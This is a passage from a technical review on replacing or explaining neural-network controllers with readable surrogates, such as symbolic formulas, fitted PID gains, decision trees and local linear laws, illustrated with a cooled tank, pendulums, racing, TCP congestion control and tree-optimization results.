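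The search can find the exact formula only if the engineer allows tanh as an operation. With only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the choice is between the straight line and the cubic. The cubic has six more symbols and reduces the mean squared error by about 26, so it scores better only if the penalty is below about 4.4 per symbol. A real network has no short exact formula, and the engineer has to partly guess which operations and penalty to use.

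### Tuning the constants on the return

A formula can fit the network's actions fairly well and still control the plant badly. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) shows this on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller must swing it up and then hold it upright. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the reward subtracts points for the angle from upright, the speed and the torque, so the best possible return is 0.

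TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, first trained a network. PySR then fitted formulas to the network's actions in a random sample of the states recorded during training. Finally, the constants in each formula were tuned to get the highest return in the simulator, while its structure was kept fixed.

They tried two ways of tuning the constants. CMA-ES draws many sets of constants around a current guess, runs the controller with each, and moves the guess towards the sets that did best. The other method calculates how the return changes with each constant and follows that gradient, which requires a simulator that can supply derivatives.

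| Controller | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Formula after regression alone | −1,061 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 |
| Ten-neuron network fitted to the teacher | −157 |
| Teacher network | −149 |

Tuning with CMA-ES closed 98 percent of the gap between the untuned formula and the network. The remaining 16-point difference could be chance, because returns vary greatly with the starting position and each average covers only 100 runs. However, in occasional runs a tuned formula never settles the pendulum upright, which the averages don't show.

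The best formula is also informative. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, it simplifies to

torque = −2.1·ω·cos θ − 8.4·sin θ·cos θ + 0.2·sin θ.

Near the upright position, cos θ is about 1 and sin θ is about θ, so the torque is roughly −8.2θ − 2.1ω. This is a PID controller without the integral term. When the pendulum hangs down, cos θ is about −1 and the velocity term changes sign, so the motor pushes in the direction of motion and builds up the swing. An engineer can see both parts of the strategy in the one-line formula. The formula tuned by gradient has similar gains near the upright position, 8.7 and 2.5.

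On a harder problem, where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, a longer formula reached a return of 334, compared with 383 for the network and a maximum of 500. In both problems, as with the retrained trees of Dhebar and colleagues, much of the success comes from tuning on the reward rather than copying the network.

*SINDy-RL* (2024) uses less computation by starting with a fixed list of terms, here all products of up to three measurements, instead of searching for a structure. It then uses regression to find the coefficients and remove unnecessary terms. On the same kind of swing-up task, this produced a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients that performed about as well as a network with 4,674 parameters. There was also evidence that the polynomial acted more smoothly and did better than the network when the network had overfitted to one trajectory.

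The method worked less well on a simulated flow around a cylinder, where the controller rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. The network reduced drag by 8.7 percent and the polynomial by 3.7 percent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between the two extreme actions, while the polynomial passed through a wide range of weak actions in between. A tree would represent such a switch easily, so a smooth formula is an advantage only when the task calls for smooth control.

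### A straight line for the cooled tank

The linear law for the tank, 50 + 8*e*, is tangent to the network's curve, 50 + 40·tanh(*e*/5), at the setpoint. The slope there is 40/5, or 8 percent per kelvin, which an engineer would call a proportional gain of 8.

At 1 K above the setpoint, the law and the network differ by about 0.1 percentage points. At 5 K, the law opens the valve to 90 percent and the network opens it to 80.5 percent. At 10 K, the law gives 130 percent, so the valve is fully open, while the network opens it to 88.6 percent. The difference alone does not show whether the extra cooling would help prevent a runaway reaction or cool the tank too far.

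One solution is to limit the output to between 10 and 90 percent, since output limits are a standard feature of industrial controllers. The law then stays within 9.5 percentage points of the network at every temperature. Another is to use the line from the earlier table, 50 + 4.9*e*, which fits best over the whole range from −10 to 10 K. But it is less accurate near the setpoint, like the refitted cubic, and at 2 K it opens the valve to 60 percent instead of 65. Using several lines, as in a tree with linear leaves, reduces this loss of accuracy.

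### Fitting PID gains by least squares

A PID controller depends on past errors, but fitting one is no harder than fitting a line. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write the controller in terms of three quantities. If *e*ₜ is the error at step *t* and Δ is the time between readings, these are

- the present error, *e*ₜ,
- the running sum, *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ + Δ·*e*ₜ, and
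- the rate of change, *D*ₜ = (*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁)/Δ.

With a constant *u*₀ for the normal valve position, the action is

*u*ₜ = *u*₀ + *K*ₚ·*e*ₜ + *K*ᵢ·*I*ₜ + *K*d·*D*ₜ.

The three quantities can be calculated from the recording, so the only unknowns are *u*₀ and the gains *K*ₚ, *K*ᵢ and *K*d. Ordinary least squares finds the values that minimize the sum of (*a*ₜ − *u*ₜ)² over all steps, where *a*ₜ is the network's action at step *t*. For a PI controller, the engineer leaves out the derivative term. The solution is unique if the three quantities vary independently in the data, so a recording in which the error never changes can't determine all the gains.

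The tank's network responds only to the present error, and near the setpoint its output is almost exactly 50 + 8*e*. The best fit to data from that range is therefore *K*ₚ ≈ 8, with *K*ᵢ and *K*d close to zero. This is effectively a proportional controller rather than the PID controller the engineer wanted, and like the network, it lets the tank settle slightly above its setpoint in warm weather.

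Removing this lasting error requires integral action, which needs memory. With an integral gain of 0.5, the sum of past errors settles at 20 kelvin-minutes and supplies the extra 10 percentage points of valve opening that warm weather requires. A memoryless network cannot do this, because it always gives the same action at zero error, whatever the weather. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the general rule, the internal model principle. To cancel a disturbance exactly, even when the plant differs slightly from its model, the feedback loop must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal. A constant disturbance therefore requires an integrator.

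Giving the network a memory reduces lasting error but may not eliminate it. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) added a form of integral action to learned controllers for electrical equipment, which reduced the lasting error by up to 52 percent. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a network learned to use integral action in a simulator, but a lasting error remained when it flew a real drone. Several changes to the network and its training reduced the error, but it was eliminated only by estimating it and correcting the target by that amount. An ordinary integrator outside the network could automate this correction.

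Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also prove that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, cannot reproduce integral action exactly over unlimited time. If the error stays at 1, an integral term grows without limit, while an LSTM's output is bounded. The difference matters less in practice, because valves have limits too and an LSTM can learn the behaviour over the time spans in its training data. A valve's limits also cause a problem for the integrator. If the tank's valve is fully open for 30 minutes while the error is 3 K, the sum grows by 90 and adds 45 points to the requested opening. The valve then stays open too long after the tank has cooled. Industrial PID controllers avoid this by pausing or correcting the sum when the valve reaches its limit.

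A well-tuned PID controller may also leave little for a network to improve. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues added a recurrent network to thoroughly tuned PID controllers and trained the two together on three families of test plants. The long-term cost fell by 3.5, 3.5 and 1.9 percent. In the third family, most of the reduction seems to have come from further tuning of the PID gains.

### Fitting switched PID controllers to a racing network

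In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) started with a network that drives a simulated racing car and searched for programs that imitate it by switching between PID controllers. Their method tries short program structures first and chooses the constants that best match the network's actions. As in DAgger, it then refits the program on situations from the program's own races. Without this refitting, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a race.

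One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using only two of 29 sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. Both cases use a proportional gain of 3.97, an integral gain of 0.01 and a derivative gain of 48.79. The integral term covers only the last five readings, so for a constant error it adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 times the error, which is negligible next to the proportional term's 3.97. The program is in effect a proportional-derivative controller and would not remove a constant error.

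The programs' average lap took 62 seconds on an easy track, compared with 54 for the network, and 159 compared with 110 on a harder one. But their steering actions varied only about a quarter as much, and they completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that simple programs transfer better to new conditions. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better just because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Of the 13 that learned the easier training track, 76 and 69 percent also completed its two unfamiliar tracks. All four that learned the harder training track completed both of the others. The original result therefore does not show that the PID structure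 itself makes a controller more robust, since slower driving explains much of the difference.

### Using a network to find settings for a PID loop

PID loops hold setpoints well, but somebody has to choose the setpoints and other operating values. The IEEE Control Systems Society notes that large economic gains usually require a control layer that optimizes these values, and that model predictive control (MPC) has been the most successful technology for this. A learned agent could optimize them during development and leave PID to run the plant.

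*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller receives 180 numbers and sets three plant inputs, each between −1 and 1. These are velocity, gain (unrelated to the gains of a PID controller) and shift. The controller has to bring the plant's output to 70 while limiting energy consumption and wear. The reward at each step is −[((70 − output)/10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × wear].

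The researchers trained 50 agents with each of three learning algorithms, giving each agent 35,000 training steps and 200 test steps. The best TD3 agent held gain at −1 and shift at +1 and used velocity for small corrections. The researchers then fixed gain and shift at these values, controlled velocity with a PI controller, and tried 100 combinations of its proportional and integral coefficients. For comparison, they tuned another PI controller in the same way with gain and shift at 0.

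| Controller | Return |
|---|---|
| PI controller with neutral settings | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 agent | −204.92 |
| PI controller with the agent's settings | −203.46 |

The hybrid matched the best agent and was much more predictable. TD3's 50 training runs fell into two groups, one successful and one with very low returns. One failed agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The hybrid needs only one successful training run, because the researchers no longer need the network once they have the two settings.

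However, the experiment is weak evidence that a network was necessary. Both settings are at the ends of their permitted ranges, so an engineer could have found them by testing a PI controller at the four combinations of extreme values. A learned agent would be more useful if the best settings were harder to guess or changed with operating conditions. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* proposes a design for changing conditions, in which a network selects the next operating recipe and the PID parameters from the current state. The fixed structure gives acceptable control even early in training. But the network has to stay in service, and although engineers can read the recipe, they can't see why the network selected it.

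### Branching formulas for internet traffic

The speed of a formula matters most where a controller must run on very limited hardware. One example is congestion control, the software that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It runs inside the operating system and may have to decide again each time a packet travels to its destination and back. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (Sharan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced a neural controller of this kind with branching formulas.

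The neural network adjusts the sending rate based on how delays are changing and how many packets arrive. The researchers recorded its decisions and searched for rules that reproduced them. The rules could combine arithmetic, logical tests and an operation that measures the trend in recent readings. The resulting policy is a tree of conditions that raises the sending rate while delays are stable, slows the increase when delays start to grow, and cuts the rate when congestion becomes serious. One stored value records whether the connection is recovering from an overload.

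No single set of rules suited every connection, so the researchers grouped network conditions by how well the original controller performed in them, trained a separate neural network for each of four groups, and distilled each neural network into its own set of rules. At run time, a simple classifier compares current readings with the recorded ones and picks a set. The four sets have a similar structure and differ mainly in their thresholds and the size of their adjustments.

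They tested the rules on an emulated network. One link had a capacity of 30 megabits per second and lost some packets at random, and another link's capacity alternated between 20 and 40. The error is the mean squared difference from the ideal rate.

| Controller | Time per decision | Error with random losses | Error with changing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Aurora) | 864 µs | 26.3 | 53.2 |
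| One set of rules | 23 µs | 7.3 | 85.0 |
| Four sets of rules | 37 µs | 4.1 | 43.8 |

The four sets of rules were 23 times as fast as the network and more accurate on both links. With only one set, the error was higher than the network's when the capacity changed, so the branches were important. But each branch had its own specialized teacher, which gave the rules an advantage over the single general network. In a separate test, the researchers distilled the network into one half its size, then distilled that smaller network into rules. The average return was 832 for the original network, 641 for the smaller one and 687 for the rules. All of these results come from emulation, so they don't show how the rules would share capacity with other traffic on the real internet.

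### Interacting loops, constraints, delays and many inputs

A PID loop usually connects one measurement to one actuator, and it can work badly when loops affect each other. In a mixing tank, for example, one loop might control the temperature with a hot-water valve while another controls the level with a cold-water valve. If the tank is too cold, the first loop opens the hot valve. The level rises, so the second loop closes the cold valve, which heats the tank further and may push the temperature past its setpoint. A network that takes both errors as input can coordinate the two valves.

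Industry has standard solutions, which Skogestad (2023) defends against the view that they are outdated and hard to understand. Decoupling corrects one loop for the effect of another. In cascade control, one controller sets the target of a second, faster one. A selector handles constraints by choosing between controllers. For example, if one controller regulates temperature and another keeps pressure below its limit, the selector can send the heater the lower of their two outputs. Split-range control lets one controller use two actuators in turn, such as a cooler and a heater. These structures can make a set of PID loops quite capable, but engineers have to design them, because fitting gains to a network's actions does not produce them.

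Delays are also a difficulty. If coolant takes ten minutes to affect the measured temperature, a PID loop's integral term keeps increasing the flow during that time because the error has not yet changed. Engineers have to lower the gains, which makes the controller slow. A network that receives its own recent actions as inputs can account for cooling that has not yet taken effect. A formula can use the same inputs, but they make it longer and harder to find.

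Symbolic regression generally works poorly with many inputs. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that PySR reaches its limits with many input features or with data that require a complex formula. Using a fixed list of terms does not avoid the problem, since a cubic polynomial has up to 56 terms with five measurements and up to 1,771 with 20.

Searching for a formula is even harder when the controller has several outputs. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which distills controllers for mobile phone networks, reports that the number of candidate formulas explodes when the search covers all actions together. Its method instead finds a separate formula for each action and uses another module to correct combinations that violate joint constraints. To know what the controller will do, an engineer has to read that module as well as the formulas.

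## The case for keeping the network and using the surrogate as an explanation

Supporters of this position would let the network control the plant whenever it outperforms every readable surrogate. The surrogate would stay outside the control loop, and engineers would use it to review the design, decide what to test during commissioning, train operators and answer questions from the control room, such as why the valve has hardly moved although the tank is getting hotter.

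Keeping the network can be worthwhile even when the gain is modest. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a network to run the compressors that supply factories with compressed air. In simulation it used about 4 percent less energy than the installed industrial controller, partly because it used a demand forecast. The network also has a memory, so it would be hard to reproduce with a short formula. Bezold and colleagues checked its logic by feeding it hand-made states, including extreme ones, and by measuring how strongly each input affected its actions. Tank pressure and the forecast mattered most, as an engineer would expect. Such checks rank the inputs or explain single decisions, but they don't provide a rule that leads from the measurements to the action, as a surrogate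 does.

### What an explanation needs

A surrogate used only as an explanation can have a poor return without doing harm, but it has to match the network's actions. This rules out some changes that would improve a replacement. Cyranka and colleagues tuned the constants in their pendulum formula on the return, which can make the formula match the network less closely. The Seaquest program that Kohler and colleagues repaired by hand would be a bad explanation because it rescues divers, which the network ignores.

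An explanation can also be useful even if it is accurate in only one region. Within 2 K of the setpoint, the law 50 + 8*e* stays within 0.8 percentage points of the cooled tank's network. Between 5 and 7 K above the setpoint, 69 + 2.4*e* stays within about half a point. From these two laws, the operator can see that the network opens the valve by 8 points per kelvin near the setpoint, but only 2.4 when the tank is 6 K too hot. The second law would be a bad controller because it opens the valve to 69 percent at the setpoint instead of 50.

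*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the goal as choosing the surrogate *g* that minimizes

error of *g* on *U* + λ · complexity of *g*,

where *U* is the set of cases in which people will use the explanation and λ sets the price of complexity. For the operator's question, *U* contains only hot tanks. For a design review, it should contain every state that the network might meet.

### Linear laws around reference points

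Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, divide the states into Voronoi regions. Each region has a reference point and contains all the states that are closer to it than to any other reference point. A separate linear law approximates the network in each region. The method starts with a single region and works as follows:

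1. Run the network once and assign each state to the nearest reference point.
2. Fit each region's law to the states and actions assigned to it.
3. At regular intervals, go through the latest run again and average each law's squared error from the moment the run enters its region. If the average exceeds a limit at a state far enough from the reference point, make that state the reference point of a new region.
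4. At longer intervals, merge neighbouring regions whose laws have nearly the same coefficients.
5. Repeat, but keep the regions fixed for the last fifth of the iterations so that the newest laws can settle.

All the data come from the network's own runs, so they leave out any upset that did not occur during those runs.

The researchers tested the method on two small problems. In the first, an agent must cross a square to reach a goal in one corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. They distilled the same network 85 times and tested each surrogate in 1,000 runs. The surrogates' mean return was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network. About 13 percent of the runs were outliers, with a mean return of −8.0. The surrogate plotted in the paper has 13 regions and fails to avoid the pit from several states next to it. An engineer who relied on this surrogate would think the network more likely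 to fall into the pit than it is.

The second problem was the car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The surrogates' mean return was 93.53, slightly above the network's 93.48, and the best surrogate had 32 regions. But when the researchers plotted the force for every position and velocity, the area in which the car pushes left was much smaller for the surrogate than for the network. This surrogate can therefore replace the network successfully, but as an explanation it gives the wrong direction of force in part of the state space. Deproost and colleagues scored their surrogates by return and compared the plots by eye, without reporting an error on separate test states, so their results mainly support using the surrogates as replacements.

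The reader gets a table of reference points, each with its own law. For example, when the car is near position −0.592 and almost at rest, the force is −0.375*x* + 3.004*v* − 1.205, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity. Each law is easy to read, but finding the one that applies means comparing the distances from the car's current state to 32 points. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the regions hard to interpret, and suggest using rules on individual measurements in future. They expect the nearest-point search to work badly with many measurements. In a plant, somebody would also have to decide how many kelvin count as much as one bar when calculating distance.

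### ORCAID's oblique regions

*ORCAID* describes its regions with conditions instead of reference points. The method runs the network and groups the visited states into clusters. It then draws new states around randomly chosen cluster centres and records what the network does in each. This sampling keeps states near the setpoint, where a plant spends most of its time, from dominating the fit.

To split the states, the method tries many random boundaries, each based on a weighted sum of measurements. It fits a linear law on each side and keeps the boundary with the smallest squared error, then adjusts that boundary if the error is still too large. After growing the tree, it merges adjacent regions if a single law fits both almost as well, and drops from each law the measurements that hardly affect it.

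For the car in the valley, the method produced two rules. With position *x* and velocity *v* scaled from 0 to 1, the force is 0.8*x* + 0.4 in one region, which pushes the car right, and 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9 in the other, which pushes it left. Three weighted sums determine which rule applies. The rules matched the return of the network they were distilled from, which was a different network from the one Deproost and colleagues used. For a pendulum, the method produced four regions, while an ordinary decision tree ran to more than 200 lines. An interactive tool lets the reader set a state with sliders and see its region and rule, and so find how far a measurement has to change before another rule applies. This would be useful for training operators.

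The paper scores return separately from fidelity, which is the mean squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's actions on test states. The table compares ORCAID with Cubist, an older method that also fits linear laws but tests one measurement at a time. Size is the number of coefficients and conditions, and returns are percentages of the network's return.

| Task | Return: ORCAID | Return: Cubist | Error × 1,000: ORCAID | Error × 1,000: Cubist | Size: ORCAID | Size: Cubist |
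|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 98% | 97% | 17 | 22 | 24 | 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 95% | 24 | 21 | 59 | 250 |
| Pole on a cart | 84% | 82% | 15 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Swimming robot | 90% | 101% | 59 | 36 | 62 | 2,761 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 85% | 51 | 42 | 3,215 | 7,500 |

ORCAID's surrogates are smaller on all nine tasks in the paper, but Cubist's match the network more closely on seven. For the pole on a cart, Cubist halves the error with only eight more coefficients and conditions, so it would be the better explanation. For the swimming robot, few engineers would read Cubist's 2,761 coefficients and conditions to get a smaller error.

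When a surrogate is used as an explanation, choosing it by its return can be a mistake. For the pole on a cart, Cubist with a single linear law achieved 101 percent of the network's return. Adding a second rule made it describe the network better, reducing the error from 17 to 12, but its return fell to 63 percent.

ORCAID also uses DAgger. Without it, the return of a small surrogate for the swimming robot fell from 90 to 72 percent of the network's. The benefit is less clear when the surrogate is used as an explanation, because the network may never visit the states that DAgger adds.

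The best evidence for this position comes from an experiment that used surrogates to find faults in the network. Many robots are symmetrical, so a law that works in one posture should often work in the mirror image. The researchers took a region from a surrogate, reversed the sign of one measurement in its conditions and applied the region's law in the mirrored region, while the network controlled the robot everywhere else. A higher return means the network was making poor choices there. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, this test revealed a weakness in six of nine trials with surrogates that had only two regions, and the return rose by up to 5.8 percent. On their own, those surrogates achieved only 72 percent of the network's return, so a surrogate too crude to control a robot can still help engineers locate faults in the network. The same test revealed no weakness on a simulated robot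 arm.

### Copying the decisions that matter most

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses a single linear surrogate for all states and focuses on which decisions the surrogate should get right. The method runs the expert policy once and records each state and the value Q(s,a) of every possible action. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need to query the expert again, so it could work from stored records that include these values.

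The surrogate gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the measurements, and turns the scores into probabilities. The reader sees one weight per measurement for each action. The fitting procedure chooses the weights to maximize

*A* − η·*L*.

*A* is the average advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), of the surrogate's actions, or how much return they gain or lose compared with the expert's. *L* is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and η sets its weight. A large η makes the surrogate imitate the expert everywhere, while a small one lets it concentrate on states where the choice of action affects the return.

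The two terms come from a lower bound on the surrogate's return minus the expert's:

*A* − γ*D*²/(2(1 − γ)³).

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and *D* is the largest total difference between the two sets of action probabilities in any one state. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of *D*² is 495,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once *D* reaches about 0.014. The bound gives a reason to include both terms in the objective, but the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

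One test was a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, designed so that different actions produced the same force. Pure imitation penalizes the surrogate for choosing an equivalent action, even though both actions have the same advantage. Including the advantage gave higher and more consistent returns than imitation alone with three, five or ten recorded runs. In the mountain-car task, which had 50 actions, imitation alone was enough.

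The researchers also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset. The agent used an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, and a standard analysis suggested that most of its many inputs were important. The surrogate reduced to a simple rule: buy if the volume of the best buy offers exceeds that of the best sell offers, and otherwise bet that the price will fall. The rule made a profit in a simulation without transaction costs.

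Dispoto and colleagues report returns but no separate fidelity score, so it is hard to tell how well this rule explains the expert, which may trade on other signals and earn a similar profit. The advantage term makes this problem worse. When the cooled tank is 0.2 K above its setpoint, the network opens the valve to about 52 percent, but 45 percent would work nearly as well, so a surrogate with a small η could choose 45. That would barely affect its performance as a controller, but an operator using it to understand the network would get the wrong valve position, so η should be large when the surrogate is used as an explanation.

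### One global surrogate or many local ones

A single surrogate covers every state and gives the reader one rule to learn, but it averages over situations in which the network behaves differently. Local surrogates are more accurate, but each covers few states, and someone must decide which one to use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how each neighbourhood is defined, what share of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where the local and global surrogates disagree.

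Borders between regions can create behaviour that the network does not have. Suppose the tank's two local laws meet at 4 K. Just below the border, 50 + 8*e* gives 82 percent. Just above it, 69 + 2.4*e* gives 78.6 percent, so the valve appears to close as the tank gets hotter, which never happens with the network. The jump is larger for the car in the valley. At position −0.592, the laws printed by Deproost and colleagues switch at a velocity of 0.021, and the force jumps from −0.92 to +0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The network's force also changes direction, but less abruptly.

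Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, avoid jumps by blending the laws. Each law has a weight that rises and falls smoothly with the state, and the surrogate's action is the weighted average. The blended action can still differ from the network's. In the tank, equal weights at 4 K would open the valve to 80.3 percent, while the network opens it to 76.6 percent. The reader also has to combine several laws to calculate one action.

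Their framework can fit a global surrogate to samples from all states. It can also train a local one, first for 2,000 steps on samples near a chosen state, then for about 500 steps that add global data, and finally for 50 steps that compare the plant's response under the two controllers. An engineer can then combine several local surrogates into one that covers a larger region. In the pendulum example, the engineer starts with the controller's global rules, which depend mainly on angular velocity, and then examines what happens when the pendulum leans one way while still moving.

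A language model lets the engineer ask questions in ordinary words. It selects the type of surrogate and turns the rules into a short report, which adds another step where errors can enter. In the published example, the rules give a negative force when the pendulum leans to the negative side and is barely moving. The report describes this force as a push to the right, which is backwards if positive means right, as it usually does.

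### The objection that it explains the wrong controller

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust either model.

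A surrogate can also choose the same action as the network for a different reason. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that when measurements are correlated, an explanation may depend on different ones than the original model does. Suppose a plant's coolant flow and pump power rise and fall together. The network might use the flow and the surrogate the power, and nobody would notice until the flow sensor failed and operators looked for the problem in the wrong place. The developers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Users may not notice a bad explanation, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) examines how misleading surrogates can lead them to trust untrustworthy models.

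*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports that surrogates in prediction tasks could match a network closely and still miss what made it more accurate than simpler models. Some did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. This is especially a problem for the case made here, because a plant keeps its network for that extra performance. If the network saves energy by reacting to forecasts during a few hours a week, a surrogate that matches it only in the other hours has high fidelity but does not explain the saving.

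Supporters reply that an inexact model can be useful as long as its users know its error and its range. Control engineers already work this way when they use a linear approximation of a nonlinear plant near its operating point. For the tank, the surrogate would be described as "50 + 8*e*, accurate to within 0.8 percentage points at temperatures within 2 K of the setpoint". *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures error similarly, by comparing the surrogate with the original model on 50,000 artificial samples within a fixed radius.

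An engineer can use sampling to bound how often the surrogate exceeds its stated error. If the engineer draws 3,000 new states independently from those the network visits, and the surrogate is within its stated error in all of them, then with 95 percent confidence it exceeds that error in less than 0.1 percent of such states. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) derives the number of examples needed for a guarantee of this kind when fitting a tree. The guarantee applies only to the kind of states the engineer sampled, and states from consecutive minutes in a plant are too similar to count as independent.

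The claim that users cannot tell which explanations are wrong is also weaker in a control room than elsewhere. The network's action is always available, so a program can compare it with the surrogate's at every step and withdraw the explanation when the two differ too much. Engineers can also test whether the two controllers agree for the same reason by running both on hypothetical states, changing one measurement at a time as Bezold and colleagues did, and checking that they respond alike. In the pump example, this test would show that only the network responds to the flow.

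This answers much of the objection for normal operation, but less for rare upsets. Bezold and colleagues warn that readable surrogates may be reliable only where the training data are dense. A comparison program can alert operators that the surrogate no longer matches the network, but it cannot give them a better explanation. The plant then needs a procedure that works without an explanation, such as handing control to a PID loop that the operators already understand.

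## The case for training a readable controller directly

Supporters of the fourth position would train a readable controller directly instead of fitting a surrogate. They choose a readable form first, such as a tree with eight leaves or a PID loop, and then search for the version that earns the highest return on the control task itself. Engineers then read the same controller that runs the plant, so nobody has to ask whether it matches a network. The search also doesn't use a small controller's limited capacity to copy a network's quirks.

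### Why copying a better controller can go wrong

Imitation works badly when a surrogate is too simple to do everything its teacher does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small test problem in which a driver chooses among three lanes. One is slow but safe. The other two earn more reward for the same distance, but there is a penalty for hitting their potholes. The best controller drives in the fast lanes and switches before each pothole. A shallow tree has too few tests to time every switch, so it should use the slow lane where it cannot avoid the potholes. When the depth limit was tight, VIPER still copied the fast driving and earned little, while trees trained on the reward used the slow lane and earned more. The researchers designed the problem to produce this effect, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

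Suppose a network runs a reactor close to its temperature limit, where the yield is higher, and stays below the limit with fine valve movements. A decision tree with only four valve settings can't make these movements, so it should keep the reactor cooler. An engineer could not learn this from the network's actions, because the network doesn't need the extra margin.

### The best possible tree of a given size

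In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) measured the return that imitation loses in this way. Their method, OMDT, finds the best tree of a given size and can prove that no better one exists. It requires a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them.

The method describes a controller by x(s,a), the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The return is then a simple sum over all states and actions,

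Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a),

where r(s,a) is the expected reward. For each state, the number of departures must equal the number of starts plus the discounted number of arrivals. Maximizing the sum under this condition alone gives the best controller of any size. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that force the controller to be an axis-aligned tree, so x(s,a) is zero unless the tree chooses a in s. A solver then searches for the best combination while lowering an upper bound on what any such tree could achieve. When the bound meets the best tree found so far, that tree is optimal.

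Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven tests. VIPER learned from the exact optimal policy and exact Q-values, the best possible teacher. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 0 is a random controller and 1 is the best controller of any size.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake, 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
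| Crossing a frozen lake, 12 × 12 grid | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Ordering stock | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights at a junction | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did better on eight of the 13 problems, equally well on three and worse on two. On the larger frozen lake, where the agent slips and has to avoid holes, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, although the tree itself never reaches that area, and it fell into holes on the left. Running VIPER for longer would not easily have fixed this. The results also suggest that a readable controller can lose very little performance in small problems, since the seven-test trees came close to the best controller of any size in eight of the 13.

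But the method does not scale well. Tic-tac-toe already requires about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints, and VIPER found a much better tree in 21 seconds than OMDT found in two hours. Engineers would also first have to divide a plant's continuous measurements into intervals, which would have given millions of states in the heating study by An and colleagues.

### Training trees with networks and gradients

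Topin and colleagues use a neural network to build the tree, which avoids listing all the states. During training, the network that chooses actions receives only bounds on the measurements. For the cooled tank, the bounds might start at −10 and 10 K. The network can either set the valve or test whether *e* is above some value, which carries a small penalty. If it tests whether *e* is above 0 K and the result is yes, the bounds become 0 and 10 K, and it chooses again. The bounds return to −10 and 10 K after each valve setting. Because the network's choices depend only on the test results so far, a program can follow every possible sequence of results and print the policy as a tree. The network is no longer needed after that, because the tree is an exact copy of its policy.

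Without a depth limit, the direct method's gain in return over VIPER was small. On the pothole problem, its best variant scored 49.2 out of 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. On a problem about making items in the right order, both methods could reach the best possible return, but the direct method's trees had an average depth of 3.9, compared with about 6 for VIPER's.

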